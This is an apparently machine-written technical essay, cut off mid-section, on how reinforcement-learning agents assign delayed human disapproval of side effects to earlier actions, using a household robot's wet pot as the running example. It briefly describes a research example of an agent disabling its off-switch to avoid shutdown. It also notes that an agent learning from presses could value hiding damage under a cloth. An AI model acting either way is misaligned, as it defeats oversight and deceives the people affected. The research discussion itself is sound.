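# Temporal Credit Assignment for Delayed Human Disapproval of Side Effects

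## Approval, side effects and the three parts of the delay

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later outcome. *Credit Assignment* (2023) defines it as the process that links a delayed outcome to each action in a sequence. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them. It becomes awkward when the score comes from a person who is objecting to damage the agent did some time ago while working on another task.

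An agent is a robot or program that acts in steps. At each step it has a state, which is the description of its surroundings available to it, and it picks an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, which *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) writes as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T), where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t. An episode is one run from start to end, such as an afternoon's housework. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state, and the agent searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

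In learning from approval, a person supplements or replaces that function. The person watches the agent and gives approval signals, which are positive or negative numbers that judge what it has done. The simplest arrangement has two buttons, "good" and "bad". This is useful because people who could neither program a reward nor steer the robot themselves can often still tell whether it is doing well. In the best-known method, TAMER (2009), the agent learns to predict the person's signals and then prefers the actions with the best predictions. The person needs time to assess the behaviour and deliver a judgement (*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, 2020), so the agent is uncertain which time steps a signal is about. Credit assignment here means deciding how much of the signal each earlier action should receive.

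A side effect is an unwanted change that an agent causes in addition to the intended effects of its task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives the examples of a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks people on the pavement, and a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The car's driving was optimal for travel time, but its model of the world was incomplete, and designers cannot list every such omission beforehand. This is a large part of the case for approval, because someone who lives with the robot can object to things that nobody thought to write down.

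### The wet pot

Suppose a household robot makes one decision a second. It puts a wet pot on a wooden table and goes on to other work. A pale ring becomes visible in the wood after 300 seconds. The owner, who is elsewhere, sees the ring 900 seconds later and takes 1 more second to press "bad". By then the robot is folding towels. The press comes 1,201 seconds, or 1,201 decisions, after the action that caused the side effect (the responsible action).

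Those 1,201 seconds are a sum of three quite different things:

total delay = effect latency + noticing latency + reaction time = 300 + 900 + 1

Effect latency is the time from the responsible action until its side effect can be seen. Noticing latency is the time from then until a person sees the side effect, and reaction time is the time from seeing it to giving the signal. Reaction time is less than 0.1% of the total delay here, so a method that corrected for it perfectly would still be off by 20 minutes.

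Yet reaction time is the part of the delay that approval-learning methods model. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that researchers often spread a signal evenly over a window set by average human reaction time. This is reasonable when the person is watching closely. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people train agents in three computer games by moving a mouse pointer to show, moment by moment, how well the agent was doing. They moved every signal back by 2 seconds in a bowling game and by 1 second in two maze games, delays they chose after trying it themselves. In the maze games, the agents' success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than that of the same algorithm without a person. The fixed shift was good enough even though, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, reaction time varies with the person and the task. In their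 hide-and-seek game, people with quicker reflexes trained better agents, probably because their signals landed closer to the right moment.

The delay needs correcting for even at this scale. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) found that human feedback could harm an agent's learning when the agent applied each signal to the current step. The paper treats the delay as random because it depends on how hard the person is concentrating and how complicated the scene is.

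The randomness of the delay makes credit assignment harder than its length does. If every owner pressed "bad" exactly 1,201 seconds after every mistake, the robot could count back 1,201 decisions and find its mistake with the pot, just as the bowling agent counts back 2 seconds. It would need a longer memory, but that is easy to provide. Effect latency and noticing latency prevent this because neither has a typical value.

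Effect latency depends on the world. A vase breaks as soon as the robot knocks it over, a wet glass takes minutes to leave a ring on a table, and a freezer door left ajar may take a day to spoil anything. The latency of the same action can also vary, because a varnished table resists water for longer than a bare one.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, recorded a small case of the same thing when they put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. In one session the robot dropped a coffee capsule on the floor, went through the motions of loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain water. A customer who missed the drop would have had only the cup to go by, and the cup came later. (This was a failure at the robot's own task, so it does not count as a side effect, but the timing works in the same way.)

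Noticing latency depends on where the person is looking, and the best measurements of it come from the coffee robot study. Stiber and colleagues measured the time from when a customer could first have recognised an error to the customer's first visible or audible reaction, which includes both noticing latency and reaction time. Over 43 errors, the mean was 18.81 seconds and the standard deviation was 36.56. Since these times cannot be negative, a standard deviation nearly twice the mean implies many quick reactions and a few very slow ones. Phones distracted people in 38 per cent of the sessions. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee paid less attention on later visits, looking at a phone or walking off while the robot worked, as one would expect, though the sample is tiny.

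Laboratory delays are much shorter. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five participants reacted on average 0.02 seconds before the point the researchers marked as the start of the error, with a standard deviation of 2.21 seconds. They were watching the robot and could see the error coming. The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between them to measure inattention alone, and neither asked anyone to press a button. Still, 19 seconds is probably low for a household, where nobody is waiting for a ring to form on a table. The coffee customers were waiting for a drink they had ordered, and their sessions averaged about five and a half minutes, so a delay as long as the pot's could hardly have appeared in the data.

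The laboratory result also shows that the three-part split doesn't apply when people disapprove of an action because they foresee its effect. An owner who happened to be watching as the robot lowered the dripping pot could press "bad" a second later, before the wood was marked, and the ordinary methods would work. The difficulty arises only when the person judges by the result.

### How research on side effects treats delay

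The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues sorts side effects by seven properties:

- severity, from mild to safety-critical
- reversibility, whether anyone can undo the effect
- avoidability, whether the agent can do its task without causing it
- frequency, common or rare
- stochasticity, whether it always follows from the same conditions or only sometimes
- observability, how far the agent can sense the effect or the conditions that trigger it
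- exclusivity, whether it stops the agent from finishing its task

The survey's seven properties don't include latency, so a ring that takes five minutes to appear would be classified the same way as one that appears at once. Observability is the closest property, but it covers what the agent's sensors can detect, not when the effect appears or whether a person has seen it. According to the survey, when someone else supplies the feedback, the agent may only need to observe the conditions that trigger the damage. The robot would then not need to see the ring, as long as its state records that the pot was wet and the table was wooden.

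The survey mentions delay as one of several difficulties with feedback, which "may be biased or delayed or both", and this affects what the agent learns. It cites work on bias and on learning from fewer samples, but none on delay, and it does not distinguish a slow effect from an inattentive owner. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, the repository of real incidents that accompanies the survey, gives details such as the setting, a description, the place and the date, but the date doesn't help in working out how long the damage went unseen.

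In their technical work, the same researchers explicitly assume there is no delay. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) first define a side effect broadly, as an event that occurs with probability N(ζ, E) when the agent follows trajectory ζ in environment E. This definition allows for effects that depend on a whole sequence of actions. However, they limit their study of feedback to what they call Markovian side effects, which an observer sees immediately after a single action in a single state, and they list immediate feedback from the person as one of the method's requirements.

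Their approval procedure shows how much the assumption helps. The agent picks a state and an action at random and asks whether that action is acceptable there. A "no" adds a fixed penalty to that pair alone. Because the question names the action, the agent doesn't have to work out which action the human disapproved of. In two simulated tasks, pushing a box around a rug and driving through puddles, about 500 questions substantially reduced side effects, provided the answers were "no" for mild as well as severe damage. So disapproval can teach an agent to avoid side effects when the agent knows what the disapproval is about and its state includes the relevant facts. In the box task, learning got worse when the type of floor surface was removed from the state.

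The wet pot falls outside the Markovian definition, even though a single action caused the ring, because nothing is visible when the pot touches the table. Saisubramanian and colleagues single out a different case that their method cannot handle, in which the penalty for a trajectory does not break down into penalties for individual actions. The ring's penalty belongs entirely to putting down the pot, but the robot has no way of knowing that.

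The same assumption appears in work published after the survey. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, study a robot that chooses among several ways of asking for feedback, from simple approval to tracking the person's gaze. They define side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of the robot's actions, and assume that human feedback, when available, is immediate and accurate.

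Related research on impact measures has paid more attention to slow effects. Impact measures are penalties that discourage an agent from changing its surroundings, and they do not need a person to watch the agent. A common version compares the result of the agent's action at each step with the result of doing nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that this comparison misses delayed effects, which it defines as those not visible immediately after the action.

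*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that will be shut down permanently unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The agent is penalized for changing how well it could pursue an auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. If it disables the switch now, the attainable value for that goal is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If it does nothing for one step, the value is γ/(1 − γ), because it can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is 1. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

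The usual fix is a rollout, in which the agent uses a model of its environment to simulate what would follow its action and what would follow inaction, then compares the two futures at a later time. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that the rollout has to be long enough to include the delayed impact. In the pot example, a 299-second rollout ends with the table still unmarked.

Even a penalty that looks far enough ahead to detect a delayed side effect may not give the agent a reason to prevent it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that must open a door to do its task, but leaving the door open will later lead to a broken vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door. From then on, the penalty compares its actions with a future in which it does nothing and the vase breaks, so it gains nothing by closing the door. A robot under such a penalty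 would have no reason to go back and lift the pot while the table could still be saved. The paper recommends comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start.

Rollouts also require a model that can predict the damage. A robot whose model covers pots and tables, but not what standing water does to wood, could simulate the full 20 minutes and find nothing wrong. The owner's "bad" would then be its first evidence of the ring, and would arrive while the robot was busy with the towels.

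## How TAMER divides a signal among the last few seconds of actions

When the owner finally presses "bad", the robot needs a rule for turning that press into a change of behaviour. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method designed for trainers who cannot program. TAMER divides each press among the actions of the last second or so, in proportion to how likely each one is to be the action the trainer meant. Later methods borrow this rule or depart from it.

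### A model of the trainer

TAMER assumes that the trainer has a function H(s, a) in mind, the approval that action a deserves in state s. The agent cannot see H, so it learns an estimate of it, written Ĥ. In the 2009 version the estimate is a weighted sum. The agent describes each state and action by a list of numbers, called features and written φ(s, a) here, and multiplies each feature by a learned weight:

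Ĥ(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

It then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval:

π(s) = argmax_a Ĥ(s, a)

A TAMER agent considers only the approval it predicts for its next action, because Knox and Stone treat the trainer's approval as a judgment that already accounts for later consequences. Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, which adds up expected future rewards, a TAMER agent won't accept a loss now for a gain ten steps later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because predicted approval takes the place of a task reward.

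Ĥ can be inaccurate and still make the agent behave as the trainer wants, if it ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H does. This is one reason a few games' worth of key presses can be enough. Always taking the top-ranked action also produces some exploration, because each "bad" lowers the prediction for the action it is credited to, until another action ranks higher and the agent tries that one. But this depends on the trainer knowing which actions are bad. Knox and Stone say that the agent needs another way to explore if there are actions the trainer is unaware of or cannot value.

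Learning is simple if the agent acts slowly enough. At each step, it subtracts the approval it had predicted from the signal h that has arrived since the previous step, then adjusts its weights to shrink the difference. Knox and Stone's Tetris agent works this way. It places less than one piece a second, so the trainer can judge each placement before the next one.

When no signal comes, the agent leaves its model unchanged. Knox and Stone point out that the trainer may not be paying attention, or may have left, satisfied with the result. This rule suits side effects because, during the 1,200 seconds before the owner sees the ring, a TAMER robot does not treat silence as approval for putting a wet pot on a wooden table.

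### Dividing one press among several actions

The other task was Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out of a valley. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for a person to respond to each action, so a trainer's press is a response to something that happened a few steps earlier.

Knox and Stone deal with this by assuming a delay density f, a probability distribution for the time between an action and the signal meant for it. They suppose that every signal is aimed at exactly one action. (This "will undoubtedly be wrong at times", they concede, but they expect little harm from it since the credit is spread over recent events anyway.) Each step's share of the signal, its credit, is the probability that it was the target. If step i began t_i seconds before the signal and ended t_{i−1} seconds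 before it, then

c_i = ∫ f(x) dx, from t_{i−1} to t_i

with t_0 = 0, and the credits of all the steps add up to 1.

The TAMER paper plots a gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution of feedback delays as an illustration, with a hump that rises quickly and a long tail. For Mountain Car, it uses a cruder uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which makes every delay in that range equally likely and all others impossible. None of the paper's densities gives any probability to delays under 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that people cannot react faster. It supports this with a psychologist's measurements of response times in visual search.

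A uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds has a height of 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second. A step's credit is therefore 2.5 times the number of seconds it spent inside that range. Suppose the trainer presses "bad" just as a step ends:

| Step | Seconds before the press | Seconds inside the range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
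| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

TAMER gives no credit to actions older than the credit window. The agent keeps a list of recent steps and removes those whose probability of having prompted the signal is nearly zero, so it has no record of earlier actions. The credits always add up to 1, so if the person presses the button after the responsible action has left the window, TAMER still assigns the full signal to the agent's most recent actions.

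To learn from the press, the agent combines the features of the steps in the window, weighted by credit, and treats the result as if it were a single action:

Φ = Σ c_i φ(s_i, a_i)

error = h − θ · Φ

θ ← θ + α × error × Φ

Here α is the step size, which sets how far one signal can move the weights. If α = 0.1, h = −1, the agent has learned nothing yet, and each of the four steps has its own single weight, then the prediction is 0, so the error is −1. Predicted approval falls by 0.025 for the step with credit 0.25 and by 0.0375 for each of the two before it.

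At most one of those three actions was the one the trainer meant, so at least two are wrongly blamed. TAMER relies on repetition to correct this. Over many presses, a harmless action comes before "good" as well as "bad", so its prediction settles somewhere in between, while the responsible action keeps being followed by "bad". In a video game, this repetition loses a few points, but with a side effect, the damage has to happen several times before the agent can tell which action to avoid.

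### One summed error or many separate ones

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so that an agent could learn from the raw images of a game. They computed credit with the same integral but changed what the agent does with it. For one signal h, the two methods try to make these quantities small:

TAMER: (h − Σ c_i Ĥ(s_i, a_i))²

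Deep TAMER: Σ c_i (h − Ĥ(s_i, a_i))²

TAMER fits the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for all the actions in the window to the signal. Deep TAMER instead fits the prediction for each action to the signal separately, and weights each error by that action's credit.

TAMER and Deep TAMER give an untrained agent the same first update, apart from a constant factor, but their updates differ once the agent has learned to predict disapproval for some actions. Suppose it already predicts −1 for the action taken 0.30 to 0.45 seconds before the press, and 0 for the rest. TAMER's weighted total is then −0.375, so the error is −0.625 instead of −1, and the neighbouring actions get 37.5 per cent less blame than in the example above. In Deep TAMER, the prediction for that action is already correct and doesn't change, but each neighbouring action has an error of −1, as it would if the agent had learned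 nothing.

So in the summed version, an action with a bad record takes some of the blame off the others, which is desirable when only one action in the window is at fault. But the summed version also pushes the prediction for that action below −1, lower than any signal the trainer gave. Warnell and colleagues chose separate errors because they thought this was closer to the idea that a signal applies to individual actions. They offered this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't settle it because they introduced the neural network and the new error together.

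*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes another variant of TAMER, in which the agent labels each action with a weighted sum of the signals that follow it. Each signal is weighted by the action's share of it. In the Mountain Car example, the single "bad" would produce labels of 0, −0.25, −0.375 and −0.375. If the trainer pressed the key twice in quick succession, the labels would be lower.

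### What the early trials found

The trials behind these methods are small, date from 2009 to 2018, and are now mainly of historical interest. Nine people trained Tetris agents for Knox and Stone, and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of each group did not know how to program.

By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest comparable method cleared 5 at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods at the time reached much higher scores. A genetic algorithm cleared 586,103 lines, but it took 3,000 games and had learned essentially nothing in the first 500. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone later reported anecdotally that an improved agent scored roughly five to ten times as high as the original.

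The Tetris agent never had to divide a signal, so Mountain Car was the only test of the credit formula. There, TAMER agents beat a standard reinforcement learner tuned for fast learning. They also beat one tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, after which the two performed about equally. Knox and Stone report no runs with a different delay density or without dividing the signal, so it is hard to say how much the formula contributed to these results.

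*Deep TAMER* offers better evidence on that point. Warnell and colleagues used the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a bowler, releases the ball and may add spin once as it rolls. Their agent made about 20 decisions a second, and their delay density was uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds. Each signal therefore applied to about 76 decisions, each with 1.3 per cent of the credit. Trainers gave a signal roughly every 25 decisions, so a typical decision fell inside three windows. The agent also stored every signal with the decisions in its window and learned from them repeatedly, whereas the original TAMER used each signal once.

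This was imprecise, but it worked. Nine trainers gave 15 minutes of feedback each, and all nine agents ended up playing the game at least as well as their trainers, while six played better. On average, the agents overtook the trainers after seven minutes. Nine other people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images and made no progress. Warnell and colleagues think this was probably because a weighted sum cannot extract useful information from raw pixels.

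In a small comparison of delay densities, eight people trained agents under the gamma(2.0, 0.28) distribution. The results were clearly worse than with the uniform distribution. The likely reason is that trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution gives only about 1 per cent of the credit to actions that far back, while the uniform distribution gives them more than half.

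Those seconds are effect latency, the time the ball takes to reach the pins. The uniform density did better because it happened to be wide enough to include the roll as well as the trainer's reaction. Widening the window therefore helps when the effect is only a few seconds away and arrives at about the same time on every throw. However, a wider window also spreads the same signal over more decisions that didn't cause the effect. Although the choice of density matters this much, it is "largely unexplored", according to the review of intrinsic feedback.

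*DQN-TAMER* deliberately tested a wrong density, using a program in place of a human trainer. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, and it delivered each signal 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The agents that divided credit assumed a probability of one third for each delay. The paper's own method keeps separate estimates of future task reward and human approval, adds them to choose an action, and gradually reduces the weight of approval. It was the most reliable of the four methods tested, despite the wrong density.

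Naive reward shaping, the simplest way to use approval, adds each signal to the task reward when it arrives. This beat an agent that ignored the trainer when signals had no delay, but the advantage disappeared even when delays averaged less than one step.

The tolerance for a wrong density is limited evidence, because the assumed density had the wrong shape but covered the right range, so no signal ever arrived later than it allowed. Deep TAMER, which learns only from approval, also did particularly poorly in these simulations when signals were infrequent, as complaints about side effects presumably would be. The simulations also replaced the person with a program that measures distance to a goal, which is a poor substitute. The review points out that people lean towards praise and that their judgement of an action depends on the agent's recent behaviour. The second observation led to a rival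 method called COACH.

### Delay in more recent work

Since then, research on real-time feedback has mostly simplified the treatment of delay. The *GUIDE* experiments replaced the delay density with a constant, shifting every signal back by 1 or 2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues argue that a constant is reasonable when the trainer rates the agent continuously, and they say that different studies report inconsistent credit windows. For comparison, they built an improved Deep TAMER with a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds for bowling and 0.2 to 1 second for the two maze games. *GUIDE* beat it in the mazes by up to 40 percentage points in success rate. *GUIDE* also learned from the games' own rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shifting each signal instead of dividing it.

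*Pref-GUIDE* reuses the recordings of those 50 trainers to address drift in people's standards. Trainers rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different points in a session, so the method compares only ratings given within 5 seconds of each other and learns which of two pieces of behaviour the trainer preferred. It adds no new way to handle delay.

Another line of work tries to shorten reaction time. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) uses scalp electrodes to detect an involuntary brain response when a person sees a mistake. Part of this response peaks within about 0.3 seconds, so using it as feedback could eliminate most of the one-second delay before the owner of the wet pot presses the button.

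The most direct treatment of long delays comes from a neighbouring field, in which an expert watches an agent drive and takes over when it goes wrong. Taking over is a form of disapproval and has the same timing problem. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, say that late takeovers are probably common and that research has largely not addressed them. They note that an expert who takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree teaches the agent to avoid trees, but perhaps not to avoid drifting off the road before that.

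They looked at the 30 steps before each takeover. Treating all 30 as bad worked poorly, and they concluded that the steps included both good and bad actions. In their own method, the expert also rates how late each takeover was, from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had crashed or could no longer avoid crashing). The agent then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover must have a higher total cost than one that did not, if its rating was at least as high. As in TAMER's summed error, the judgement applies to the total, and the agent infers each action's share from many overlapping examples.

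On a simulated highway, agents trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, against 85 per cent for agents that learned only from the expert's own driving. When the researchers replaced the expert's ratings with rougher ones, the figure rose to 58 per cent. At a simulated intersection the gain was much smaller, about 40 per cent against 45. So even a person's rough statement of how late the signal is can help a good deal. The method ignores any mistake made before the 30-step window.

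The same experiments are relevant to TAMER's rule about silence. Zhu and colleagues also tested an older method that treats the absence of a takeover as a sign of good driving, and its agents failed in every highway run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the delays, because when experts step in late, much of the driving they let pass is already dangerous, and the agent learns to be too optimistic about it.

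A single delay density may also not be able to describe a person at all. Zhu and colleagues expect takeovers to come later as the agent improves, because the expert starts trusting it to recover. But *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same group in which people stepped in sooner, sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. Both could be true of different people or tasks. In either case, the delay would depend on how the agent behaves, and a density fixed before training would become less accurate as the agent learned.

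### The attentive trainer

Knox and Stone write that the main difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning is assigning credit for a reward to the whole history of past actions. TAMER's approach rests on their premise that an attentive human trainer removes this difficulty, because a person can consider an action's long-term effects and judge it within a moment of seeing it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal state this most plainly, calling the signal a "trivially delayed, full judgment" of the behaviour because the only delay is the time it takes to form and communicate the judgement.

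Mountain Car shows why this is attractive. To get out of the valley, the car must sometimes drive away from the goal, and a reinforcement learner has to discover through many failures that reversing helps it reach the goal later. A trainer who already knows this can press "good" the moment the car backs up. The trainer has then done the long-range credit assignment, and the agent only has to correct for the trainer's reaction time.

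In the wet pot example, the premise requires both attention, which removes noticing latency, and foresight, which removes effect latency. An owner in another room can't press the button when the robot puts down the pot, even if they know that standing water marks an unvarnished table. An owner who watches but doesn't know this sees nothing to object to.

Foresight is probably the less reliable of the two. Approval is useful against side effects that nobody thought of beforehand, but this premise requires people to recognise a bad action before it has any result. The Bowling trainers could have judged each throw as the ball left the bowler's hand, but they tended to wait until it reached the pins, even though they were watching closely under supervision, had nothing else to do, and had played the game themselves.

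At the end of the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone say they want to investigate how TAMER would have to change for tasks in which the trainer cannot evaluate behaviour within a short time, for example because the behaviour is sometimes hidden from the trainer or its results are delayed.

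## Reaching further back with eligibility traces and value functions

TAMER cannot attribute disapproval to an action that has left its credit window. Reinforcement learning has two older tools for delayed outcomes, eligibility traces and value functions, and researchers have adapted both to human feedback. An eligibility trace is a running record of past decisions that fades at each step but never quite reaches zero. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given state.

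### Real-time COACH

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after finding that people judge an action relative to the learner's recent behavior. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to cross a small grid without stepping on green squares. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

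The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs it was bad (it walked straight through the green), alright (it took a detour around the green) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the detour. Everyone therefore saw the same first step, but its mean rating was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Individual ratings varied a lot, and only the "bad" group differed significantly from the other two.

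TAMER's fixed function H(s, a) has no room for this. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it takes action a first. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), shrinks to zero as the agent adopts a good action, which would explain why trainers tend to give less praise as training goes on. This complicates late disapproval, because feedback on the same action can change as the agent's usual behavior changes. An owner who has seen five rings may press "good" when the robot puts the pot on a folded newspaper, but "bad" when it does the same a month later.

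An ordinary actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values and reports after each step whether things went better or worse than expected. On average that report equals the advantage, so COACH drops the critic and uses the person's signal instead. The policy is a formula with adjustable numbers θ, which gives action a the probability π(s, a) in state s. In the version for fast decisions, Real-time COACH, the agent does four things at each step t:

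1. It draws an action at random from the policy's probabilities and carries it out.
2. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the last step, giving f, and notes which trace the trainer has chosen.
3. It updates every trace: e ← λe + ∇π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}) / π(s_{t−d}, a_{t−d})
4. It changes the policy, using the chosen trace: θ ← θ + α f e

In step 3, λ is a fading factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything already in the trace. The new entry describes the decision from d steps ago, a fixed shift that allows for reaction time. ∇π is the direction in which to change θ to make that decision more likely, and dividing by π stops actions from dominating just because the agent takes them often. The agent computes both from its current policy, which may have changed since the decision. In step 4, a positive f makes the recorded decisions more likely and a negative f makes them less likely.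 When nobody presses anything, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change.

A decision made k steps before the newest entry has weight λᵏ. The agent stores one record the size of θ for each trace, however far back the trace reaches, and doesn't need a list of old steps. Unlike TAMER's credits, which always add up to 1, these weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a slower-fading trace also increases the effect of each press.

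A signal sometimes concerns the last moment and sometimes a long sequence, so the trainer chooses between traces. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that picked one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds. One of the researchers trained the robot using a game controller with three signals. The +1 and −1 signals used a trace with λ = 0.95, which loses half its weight in under half a second. The +4 signal used λ = 0.9999, which takes nearly four minutes to lose half. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, so a +4 applied to more or less everything the robot had done since training began.

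The robot learned all five behaviours. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4 when it got there. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. A TAMER agent with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds learned the three simpler behaviours, but it didn't learn this one or how to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.

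The demonstration used one expert trainer. The long trace suited the task because most of the robot's actions on the way to the cylinder were right, so it hardly mattered how the praise was spread across them. With a side effect, one decision in a long stretch is wrong and the rest are fine. The researchers never used the long trace for disapproval.

### A trace applied to the wet pot

The household robot makes one decision a second, so a shift of d = 1 accounts for the owner's reaction time. That leaves 1,200 decisions after the one that put the pot on the table. The table below gives the weights when the owner presses "bad".

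| Fading factor λ | Weight of putting down the pot | Combined weight of the 1,200 later decisions | The pot's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 20 | practically none |
| 0.999 | 0.30 | 699 | 0.04% |
| 0.9994 | 0.49 | 856 | 0.06% |
| 0.9999 | 0.89 | 1,131 | 0.08% |

With the factor that the TurtleBot used for disapproval, the responsible action has a weight of about 10⁻²⁷. A factor of 0.9994 keeps about half its weight, but every later decision still weighs more, as with any fading trace, because weight falls with age. A trace that didn't fade would give the responsible action 1/1,201 of the blame, the same as each fold of a towel. A long trace also includes what the robot did before it picked up the pot, which makes the share even smaller.

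Repetition could in principle solve this problem. Under the rule above, entries for decisions unrelated to the ring cancel out over many presses, because raising one action's probability lowers the others', but a lot of noise remains. If the entries are all about the same size and vary independently, a factor of 0.9994 needs roughly 2,700 rings before the pot's contribution is as large as the noise from later decisions. The TurtleBot used a variant that adjusts each action's score directly, where the entries don't cancel. With that variant, a robot that only ever heard "bad" would come to avoid whatever it does most, such as folding towels.

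### Treating disapproval as a reward

The other route is to count the press as a reward of −1 at the moment it arrives, and to let a value function carry it back. The standard update after each step is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Each state's value moves towards the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the state that came next. After the first ring, the state in which the owner is looking at a marked table has a low value. The next time round, the state just before it inherits part of that, and so on back towards the pot.

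Unlike a trace, a value function can compare futures. Suppose γ = 0.999, nothing else carries any reward, and the robot can put the pot on the wooden table or on a metal rack. The table leads to a press 1,200 seconds later and is worth about −0.3, while the rack is worth 0. Once the pot is on the table, the ring will form whether the robot folds towels or sweeps the floor. Both actions therefore have the same low value, and the robot has no reason to avoid either. A trace would assign some blame to folding the towels because it came before the press, but the value function assigns it none because it made no difference.

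During the first 300 seconds, lifting the pot off the wood also has a higher value than leaving it there, so a robot with accurate value estimates would go back for the pot. The impact penalties discussed earlier gave it no reason to do this.

This route also doesn't need a delay density. If the owner finds the ring after one minute on some days and after an hour on others, the value is an average over those days. But the discount factor has to be very close to 1, because at γ = 0.99 a press 1,200 steps away has about six millionths of its undiscounted weight.

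The drawback is that a value function needs the state to keep recording the pot for the whole 20 minutes, whereas the approval procedure of Saisubramanian and colleagues needed the state to show a wet pot and a wooden table only at the moment of the action. If the robot's state while folding towels is only "in the laundry, folding towels", it is the same state whether or not a pot is standing on the table next door. Suppose one towel session in 20 ends with a press. Folding towels then gets a value of about −0.05, and so does going to the laundry. Putting the pot on the table gets the same value as putting it on the rack, because the same states follow both.

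It also takes a lot of experience, because the update above moves the blame back by only one decision each time the sequence occurs. The robot would mark the table about 1,200 times before any blame reached the decision to put the pot there. Replaying stored experience or adding a trace to the value function speeds this up. A model of the world also helps, because the agent can make the updates without repeating the events, but the model has to predict the ring.

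Another problem is that a value function learned from presses predicts presses, not damage, so covering the ring with a cloth would have the same value as never making it. MacGlashan and colleagues warn more generally that when an agent treats feedback as reward to maximize, the trainer has to make sure there are no unintended ways to exploit it.

### Loops of praise

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) provides the best evidence on whether this works with real people. It found that earlier projects had all discounted future reward unusually steeply. TAMER's discount factor is in effect 0, and most others used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead kept only 13 per cent of its weight.

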